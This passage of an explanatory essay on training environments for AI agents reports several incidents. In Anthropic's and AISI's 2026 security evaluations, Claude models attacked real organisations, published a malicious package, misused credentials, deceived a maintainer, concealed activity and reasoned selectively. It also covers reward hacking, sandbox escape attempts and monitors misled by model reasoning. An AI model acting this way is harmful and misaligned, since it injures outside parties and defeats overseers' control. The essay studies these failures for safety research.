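The same team then trained a model on all 400 environments, which raised its average score on six standard reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train it on its previous data raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments improved an agent's mathematics more than 25,000 real programming problems did.

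### Same tasks, different software

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied the *harness*, the software between the model and its environment. They made three versions of each of five parts: the instructions, the tools, the feedback, the handling of past messages, and the required procedure. One version of the tools, for example, had meaningless names and added tools that did nothing. The versions can be combined into 3⁵ = 243 different harnesses.

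The researchers trained on 18 combinations, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts occurred equally often. Any two parts have nine such pairs, so the number of combinations must be a multiple of 9. Designs of this kind are known to need at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 combinations, so 18 is the smallest possible size. The agent cannot learn to associate a certain style of instructions with certain tool names, because the balanced set contains no such link.

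The table gives the percentage of tasks a 30-billion-parameter model completed. Claude Code was included to test the model in a third-party harness.

| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 balanced combinations | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Changing only the harness lowered the first agent's score on the same set of tasks by almost 12 points, but lowered the second's by only 1. The second agent had already seen every version of every harness part, though in other combinations. On Claude Code, a harder test, the gain was 3.6 points.

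The choice of combinations mattered as much as their number. With a smaller model, the score on unseen combinations was 37.3 after training on one harness, 48.8 after three that covered every version once, 47.9 after a random 18, and 52.8 after the balanced 18. Training on all 243 also did worse than the balanced set, even though it included the combinations used in the test. Each run had 300 steps of 16 tasks, or about 267 tasks per combination for a set of 18 and about 20 for the full set, so a longer run might favour the full set.

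None of these studies varied whether an agent's actions had real consequences, so they offer little guidance on what agents believe about this, as with the Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation.

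## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

Security exercises for language-model agents usually run in a sandbox with invented companies. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its exercises were connected to the real internet. Four of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and two of the models had reasoned that the internet was a simulation.

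### Four exercises that reached real systems

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure what a model could do for an attacker, so it runs them without the filters that block such requests in its released products. Irregular, a partner firm, built the exercises discussed here. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model actually had internet access.

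Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account, appeared on 30 July and described three incidents the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The four incidents took place in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

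- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* (January 2026) accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times later on. In between, it broke into a machine that belonged to an outside party, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* could not find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
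- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.
- *An unreleased research model* lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It took neighbouring systems on the internet for targets set up for other contestants and broke into one of them. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

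### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The models had read that they had no internet access and therefore, "arguably reasonably", took what they found for part of the exercise. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is not clear evidence that it is real. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

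The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since all four incidents came from one partner's exercises. The open connection explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

Anthropic's explanation changed within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) named two alignment failures in addition to the operational failure. The September analysis calls them *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own reports of them.

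According to the July account, Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The research model also wondered whether it was in a replica with a future date. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

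### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the researchers showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address the question in 27 per cent.

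This gap measures more than bias, because the copies answered a direct question and had not read instructions that ruled out internet access. Someone who trusts those instructions should give little weight to a single realistic output. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the instructions are wrong, and that each output would be twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One output raises the chance only to 0.2 per cent. But ten independent outputs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two explanations about equally likely, and after twenty the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet.

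The calculation fails if the simulation might be a perfect copy of the internet. A perfect copy would produce the same outputs, so no ordinary observation could count against a belief in one, however long the run lasts. Mythos 5 tended to reason as if it might be in such a copy. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Mythos 5's own answers are stronger evidence of bias. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 of about 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real.

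During a long run, the software periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The share of answers acknowledging real effects fell to near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40 per cent after the second, so the model's view of its surroundings may have depended on how the latest summary described them.

When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent.

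The researchers also used two tools that try to identify concepts in a network's internal activity. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of those actions, one of the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. This tool can produce false explanations, so Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

### Evidence that changed what the model said but not what it did

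*Resampling* means restarting a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, to measure how often the model takes a certain action. The researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The table gives approximate percentages.

| Evidence added | Says that the target may be real | Takes actions outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
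| None | 11 | 45 |
| Signs of a real system | 88 | 45 |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45 |

The model went ahead about as often when it said the target might be real as when it did not. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, signs of a real system should have made it more cautious.

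Only unambiguous evidence changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief therefore did affect its actions, but any remaining chance that the internet was simulated seems to have been enough for it to continue. A careful agent would hold back as long as there was a serious chance that the target was real.

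The research model investigated the question more thoroughly, running tests and reasoning about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments). Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. Even so, a separate copy of the model classified 66 per cent of the evidence as signs of the real internet, while the original reasoning had classified 31 per cent that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75 per cent of the replays that it was in a simulation.

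When they suggested to the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away other evidence, it at least partly agreed every time. Its agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the criticism was already in the question and the model may simply have accepted it.

The reruns also undermined the encouraging conclusion from July. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within about 130 actions. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the rate fell to zero. When they began the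 model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time.

The model would also have given up if it had been easy to do so. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, in every rerun it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Real systems assumed to be part of the exercise

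Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and it did not think it was in a simulation. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89 per cent of the time, but when they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model raised ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

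The next table shows how additional information affected its behaviour towards the company. The figures are percentages of reruns.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Took more aggressive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A record showing a business several years old | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| An instruction that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

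Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect, while more evidence that the company was real had little, because the model had already identified it as real. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The early version of Opus 4.6 did not call its surroundings simulated either. In its reasoning, it described its attacks as part of the exercise 87 per cent of the time and mentioned that the victim might be unrelated 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked what it was attacking, it said 79 per cent of the time that the machines had been built for the exercise and 21 per cent of the time that they belonged to a real participant.

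Belief in a simulation therefore accounts for at most two of the four incidents. All four models assumed that whatever they could reach belonged to the exercise. In a properly sealed exercise this is always true. What an agent can reach and what it is allowed to use coincide in every episode, as the router and the charger did, so an agent that treated them as the same would never lose reward. The incidents fit this explanation, but Anthropic has not reported testing whether training taught the models this assumption.

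### Did simulated training teach the belief?

Anthropic suggests a related explanation for the two models that did believe they were in a simulation. Many of its training environments are simulations or have no contact with the real world, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation when unsure.

Some evidence from training supports this. The researchers searched the training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was not real. They found such behaviour in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. Most involved faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model made up data, guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts. In one case, it noted that paying with a colleague's card might be misuse but did so anyway, correctly reasoning that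 it was in a sandbox.

In these kinds of task, the rate of the excuse was 0.65 per cent early in Mythos 5's training, compared with below 0.1 per cent late in the training of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model. So the excuse was unusually common in Mythos 5, the model responsible for what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident.

Other evidence counts against the explanation. If training had rewarded the excuse, the rate would probably have risen, but it had fallen to 0.14 per cent by late in Mythos 5's training. The late rate for the newer Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21 per cent, yet Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in most later tests. A model with a fixed tendency to see simulations everywhere would also be expected to show it in isolated copies, but the isolated copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the outputs to be real. The tendency appeared when the model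 had the surrounding context, which included a false statement that there was no internet access.

That statement may be enough to explain the belief. Running the same exercises without it would help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of training. The instructions and training could also work together, much as a tag on a question triggered web searches only in agents whose training had linked the tag to searching.

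The low and falling rate of this excuse in training does not rule out a learned assumption that the surroundings are fake. The search found only episodes in which a model wrote the excuse down and did something wrong. A model can make the assumption without writing it down, and if the assumption does not affect its reward, training neither strengthens nor weakens it. Narrow training is a plausible but untested explanation, because Anthropic has not compared models that differ in how much of their training was simulated.

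The excuse has two parts, that the surroundings are fake and that harmful actions are therefore acceptable. Anthropic finds the second part concerning even when the first is correct, because a model may not be able to tell reliably whether its surroundings are real. The controller trained in a copy of *Doom* failed in the real game because its tricks no longer worked, but Mythos 5's actions did work on the real internet, so its mistake was harmful to others.

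### Momentum, reward hacking and missing lessons in stopping

A model may also continue because it has already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55 per cent after one turn of its own activity in between, and in 40 per cent after three turns. The reminder was still in its context after three turns. Without the reminder, it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

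This *momentum* could explain why the model acknowledged real effects less often as the run went on, but not why it published the package. The decision to publish may have more to do with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, and Anthropic suspects they contributed to the incidents.

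To test what such environments can teach, the researchers trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. They then gave it a simulated version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the company Hugging Face in July. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 and the seven other ordinary Claude models tested never did. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to long sequences of harmful actions, but not that it caused the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 did not behave like the variant in this test.

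The third rival explanation concerns training that Mythos 5 did not receive. Anthropic had built a few environments with impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and a second without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results were within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

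On a solvable task, persistence earns reward. On an ordinary impossible task, an agent gets nothing whether it persists or stops, so neither kind of task teaches it when to stop. If the impossible task has a loophole, persistence may even earn undeserved reward. Persistence loses reward only in tasks built to reward stopping, which serve the same purpose as CoinRun levels where the coin has been moved.

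The researchers later tested a broader set of these environments. They copied a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, trained the copy with more of these environments, and compared it with the released model. Another model graded both models' reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Median biased-reasoning score | Mean |
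|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Released model | 4 | 4.1 |
| Copy with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. It shows that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that a lack of it caused the problem. The score also fell in the released model, which was trained further from the same starting point without the broader set.

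### An agent that decided the internet was real

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in which nobody had told the agents anything false about internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had left the internet open to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran a security exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that the institute had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

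In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When another user publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

Herald Business reports that the agent first considered that the whole internet might be simulated, then changed its mind because the services responded like real ones. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it concluded that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, was "genuinely real". The agent continued anyway, apparently because it had concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI says the evidence about what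 the agent believed is mixed, and does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

If the quoted reasoning reflects what the agent believed, correcting its belief about the internet was not enough, because the agent replaced it with an assumption about who was part of the exercise, as Opus 4.7 had done. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

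### What a sealed test can show

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them to compare its models. One simulation was an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on an internet that another model simulated. The next table gives the percentage of runs in that exercise with at least one severely harmful action, the percentage of runs in a separate set of coding tasks in which the model tried to leave the sandbox, and the median biased-reasoning score.

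| Model | Severe harm | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Biased reasoning (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

Models that did better on one measure did not always do better on another. Mythos 5 had a slightly better biased-reasoning score than Opus 4.8 but caused severe harm twice as often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks but still acted harmfully in a third of the exercises. An improvement in the biased-reasoning score, such as the retrained copy's, may therefore not bring an equal improvement in behaviour.

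All such tests have a deeper difficulty, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake is correct, as it was not in the original incidents. In every run with severe harm, Mythos 5 had stated that something about its surroundings was fake. In 76 per cent of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors.

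Let F stand for the model taking its surroundings for fake. The chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(F) P(harm | F) + P(not F) P(harm | not F)

Suppose a model believes a sealed test is fake in 60 per cent of runs. It acts harmfully in half of those runs and never in the others, so its rate of harmful action in the test is 30 per cent. If it believes the real internet is fake only 1 per cent of the time, its rate there will be 0.5 per cent. If it believes this 60 per cent of the time, as in the test, the rate will still be 30 per cent. The sealed test cannot show which rate to expect, because it never exposes the model to the real internet.

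A sealed test can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better. Anthropic's simulations may also make a model look less safe than it is, since the model that runs them tries to provoke bad behaviour and writes messages that sound machine-made.

Having newer models take over partway through the real transcripts avoids some of these problems, but the results were inconsistent. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time when it took over after Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing the package, but almost never when it took over after the research model had begun to attack its neighbours. The newer models were also continuing another model's actions, and for only one turn, so these reruns are little evidence of what the newer models would do from the start.

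### Isolation against realism

Testers therefore want exercises realistic enough to show how a model would behave in use, and isolated enough that the model cannot hurt anyone. AISI left the internet open to make its exercise more realistic. It now plans detailed controls on which connections an agent can make, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run security exercises without internet access by default and to confirm that each task has a solution.

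Anthropic also asks testers to give the model instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies even if the connection turns out to be open, in which case the claim would be false and the model might misread what it sees.

Live monitoring could allow more realism at less risk. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who found it concerning that the tests seemed to have no such monitoring. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. When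 the researchers gave it only the actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent. A newer monitor that blocks actions during a run caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in October Anthropic isolated its internal evaluations further by cutting them all off from the live internet, after finding more cases outside security testing. An unreleased model had submitted a real government form, either because its practice copy failed to load or because it had closed the copy by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, which they flagged as spam. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier four.

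The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cutoff will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. These restrictions protect outsiders, but internal evaluations no longer show how Claude behaves on live websites. In these tests, a model that assumes every website is a copy will now usually be right.

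Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other language models did much of the grading. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. A search in November 2026 found no report from that investigation. METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on AI-assisted research at the company is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

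## What success in training environments proves about an agent's world model

An agent can get a perfect score in training by following a false rule, but some kinds of success require an accurate model of the environment. In three papers, researchers at Google DeepMind work out which kinds do, and how much an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about its choices in another.

### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

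A *causal model* consists of a set of variables, an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the probability of each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value, without changing how the other variables depend on their direct causes, so it can change the variable's effects but not its causes.

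Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a water tank is warm, and it can see only whether the pump next to it is running. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each combination of pump state and tank temperature occurs in the agent's training records.

| | Tank warm | Tank cool |
|---|---|---|
| Pump running | 27% | 3% |
| Pump stopped | 3% | 67% |

The best policy is to bet on "warm" when the pump is running and on "cool" when it is not, which wins 94 per cent of the time. Two causal models fit the table equally well. In one, the pump's motor heats the tank. In the other, a thermostat starts the pump when the tank gets warm.

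Now somebody switches the pump on by hand. If the motor heats the tank,

P(warm | do(running)) = P(warm | running) = 27/30 = 0.9

If the thermostat controls the pump, switching it on does nothing to the tank, so

P(warm | do(running)) = P(warm) = 0.3

The right bet is "warm" in the first case and "cool" in the second. More records of the same kind would only make the four percentages more precise, so the agent could never learn from them which case it is in. It could find out by heating the tank and watching whether the pump starts.

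*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a similar pair of variables to show that adapting to a new environment can involve a hidden problem of working out what causes what. Its main theorem concerns an agent that knows which intervention has occurred and adjusts its policy without further training. The interventions are *local*, meaning they fix, shift or flip a variable without reference to any other, and they include random mixtures of such changes.

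If the agent acts optimally under all of these interventions, its policies together determine the causal model of everything that influences its reward. If it falls short of the optimum by at most a small regret δ, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

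The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose the agent must bet on whether the tank is warm or cool without seeing the pump. Somebody either turns the pump on, with probability 1 − q, or cools the tank, with probability q. If p is the unknown chance that the tank is warm after somebody turns the pump on, the tank is warm with probability (1 − q)p. The agent should therefore change its bet from "warm" to "cool" when (1 − q)p falls to one half. If an observer raises q and the agent changes its bet at q = 0.44, the observer can calculate that p = 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9, so the motor must be heating the tank.

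If each correct bet earns one point and the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, the agent may switch its bet when the chance of a warm tank is between 45 and 55 per cent. The observer's estimate of p would then fall between 0.82 and 1. With errors of this size, the observer can miss weak causal links.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The variables must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.
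- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent has nothing to learn.
- The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its reward. A bet on the tank qualifies because it does not heat the water, but a move in a platform game does not qualify.

Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change their environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

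Success in one environment does not show that an agent would succeed under every local intervention, so the theorem is little reassurance about narrow training. It is more useful as a warning that if the training data don't show whether the motor heats the tank, no learning method can guarantee good bets after somebody switches the pump on without further correct assumptions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

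### Reaching many goals requires a model of what actions do

The second result concerns an agent that pursues many goals in a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as a table of *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the state exactly and can get from any state to any other.

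A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the rug, cross it, then return to the charger", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that an observer can then reconstruct each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

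√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets across a rug in 70 per cent of attempts. An observer asks it to try 10 times and succeed either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must choose between these with its first move, turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r". The chance of at most 6 successes is 35 per cent and the chance of at most 7 is 62 per cent, so a competent robot turns right for r = 6 and left for r = 7. From this switch, the observer can infer, without watching the robot cross the rug, that it succeeds in about 7 of 10 attempts.

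Longer goals make the estimate more precise. For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the largest possible error is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent at depth 501 must have learned the probability to within 0.1.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the bound allows an error of up to 0.0067 at depth 51 and a 10 per cent failure rate. That is nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent could act as if the accident never happens.

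Richens and colleagues also prove that no such reconstruction is possible for an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve on the next step. To cross the rug in one step, the robot only has to know which of two routes is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the routes work 90 and 60 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent. The sequence models trained on taxi routes had different objectives, but they too got almost every single step right without an accurate map.

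The theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that could reach every goal inside Ha and Schmidhuber's copy of *Doom* would contain an accurate model of the copy, including its monsters that never fire. The transition probabilities also don't necessarily show what causes what within a state. If the robot's records show the pump and the tank changing in the same step, the robot could plan perfectly without knowing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

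### Predicting choices in a new environment

Both proofs need an observer who can test the agent under many interventions or goals. A developer may have only records of what the agent did in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what can be inferred from such records about the agent's choices in other environments. They assume that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected reward according to an internal causal model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

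Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI cannot tell apart. In the table, a 1 under a treatment means that the patient does well. The last four columns show what would happen if a second drug held everyone's blood pressure at 1, according to two causal models that the AI might have learned.

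| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share doing well | – | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

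Both models fit all the training data, in which treatment 1 works better. Once patients take the second drug, an AI with Model A would still choose treatment 1, but one with Model B would choose treatment 0.

The records do narrow the possibilities. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. The other 60 per cent never had that blood pressure in training, so a model can assign them any outcome. Write P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the two treatments, Z for blood pressure, and Y = 1 for a patient who does well. The smallest advantage that the AI could expect from treatment 1 is then

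P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P₀(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P(Z = 0) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

and the smallest advantage of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. An observer can rule out one treatment only if the smallest advantage of the other is above zero. Here neither is, so the AI might choose either. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, and the first two terms had differed by the same 0.2, the smallest advantage of treatment 1 would have been 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The observer could then have ruled out treatment 0.

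Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the training environment (by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between probability distributions), the two limits fall to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also pursue its own stand-in for the patient's health, as the CoinRun agents pursued a stand-in for the coin. If the stand-in indicates health in at least 90 per cent of cases where the patient does well, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the stand-in is related to health, both limits are −1, so we can learn nothing from the records.

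The same is true if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. In that case, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of training data can rule out any decision.

### Objections to applying the theorems to real systems

No real agent is competent at every goal of a given depth. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers could still reconstruct the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with goal depth at the rate the theorem predicts.

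*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only a low average regret and allows the agent to choose at random. Its guarantee is weaker because the bound on the average error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce that term. An agent with an average regret of 5 per cent could also fail completely at one goal in 20, perhaps the most important one.

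Real agents also rarely see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of it, but concedes that the result is counterintuitive because it applies even to an agent to which every state looks the same. The proof's goals refer to the hidden states, and the best way to reach them is to choose one of two options and then move at random. The agent therefore needs to know the odds but does not need to navigate, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed mattered.

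Nayebi instead defines the tests by what the agent can observe. An agent that does well on them must remember any difference in its past that clearly changes the right answers. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. The agents in Suau's T-Maze forgot the colour of the signal because their goals never tested whether they remembered it.

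Another objection is that some actions are irreversible. The theorem assumes that the agent can always return to its earlier state, which Nayebi considers compatible with realistic control problems. But a robot can fall down the stairs, and an agent can delete the only copy of a file. The proof relies on repeated attempts, which are impossible for an action that the agent can take only once.

Reconstructing the model also requires the observer to try many goals. The number of goals grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. An environment with 20 states, 5 actions and goals of depth 50 requires about 100,000. A picture with only 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Richens and colleagues leave methods that work at larger scales to future research. They also stress that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent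 uses it to plan.

The most basic difficulty is that the first two theorems assume the agent is competent. To apply Richens and Everitt's result, a developer has to know already that the agent performs well under a large set of interventions. That is usually what the developer wants to find out, and the evidence for it has to come from tests.

### What a clean test record proves
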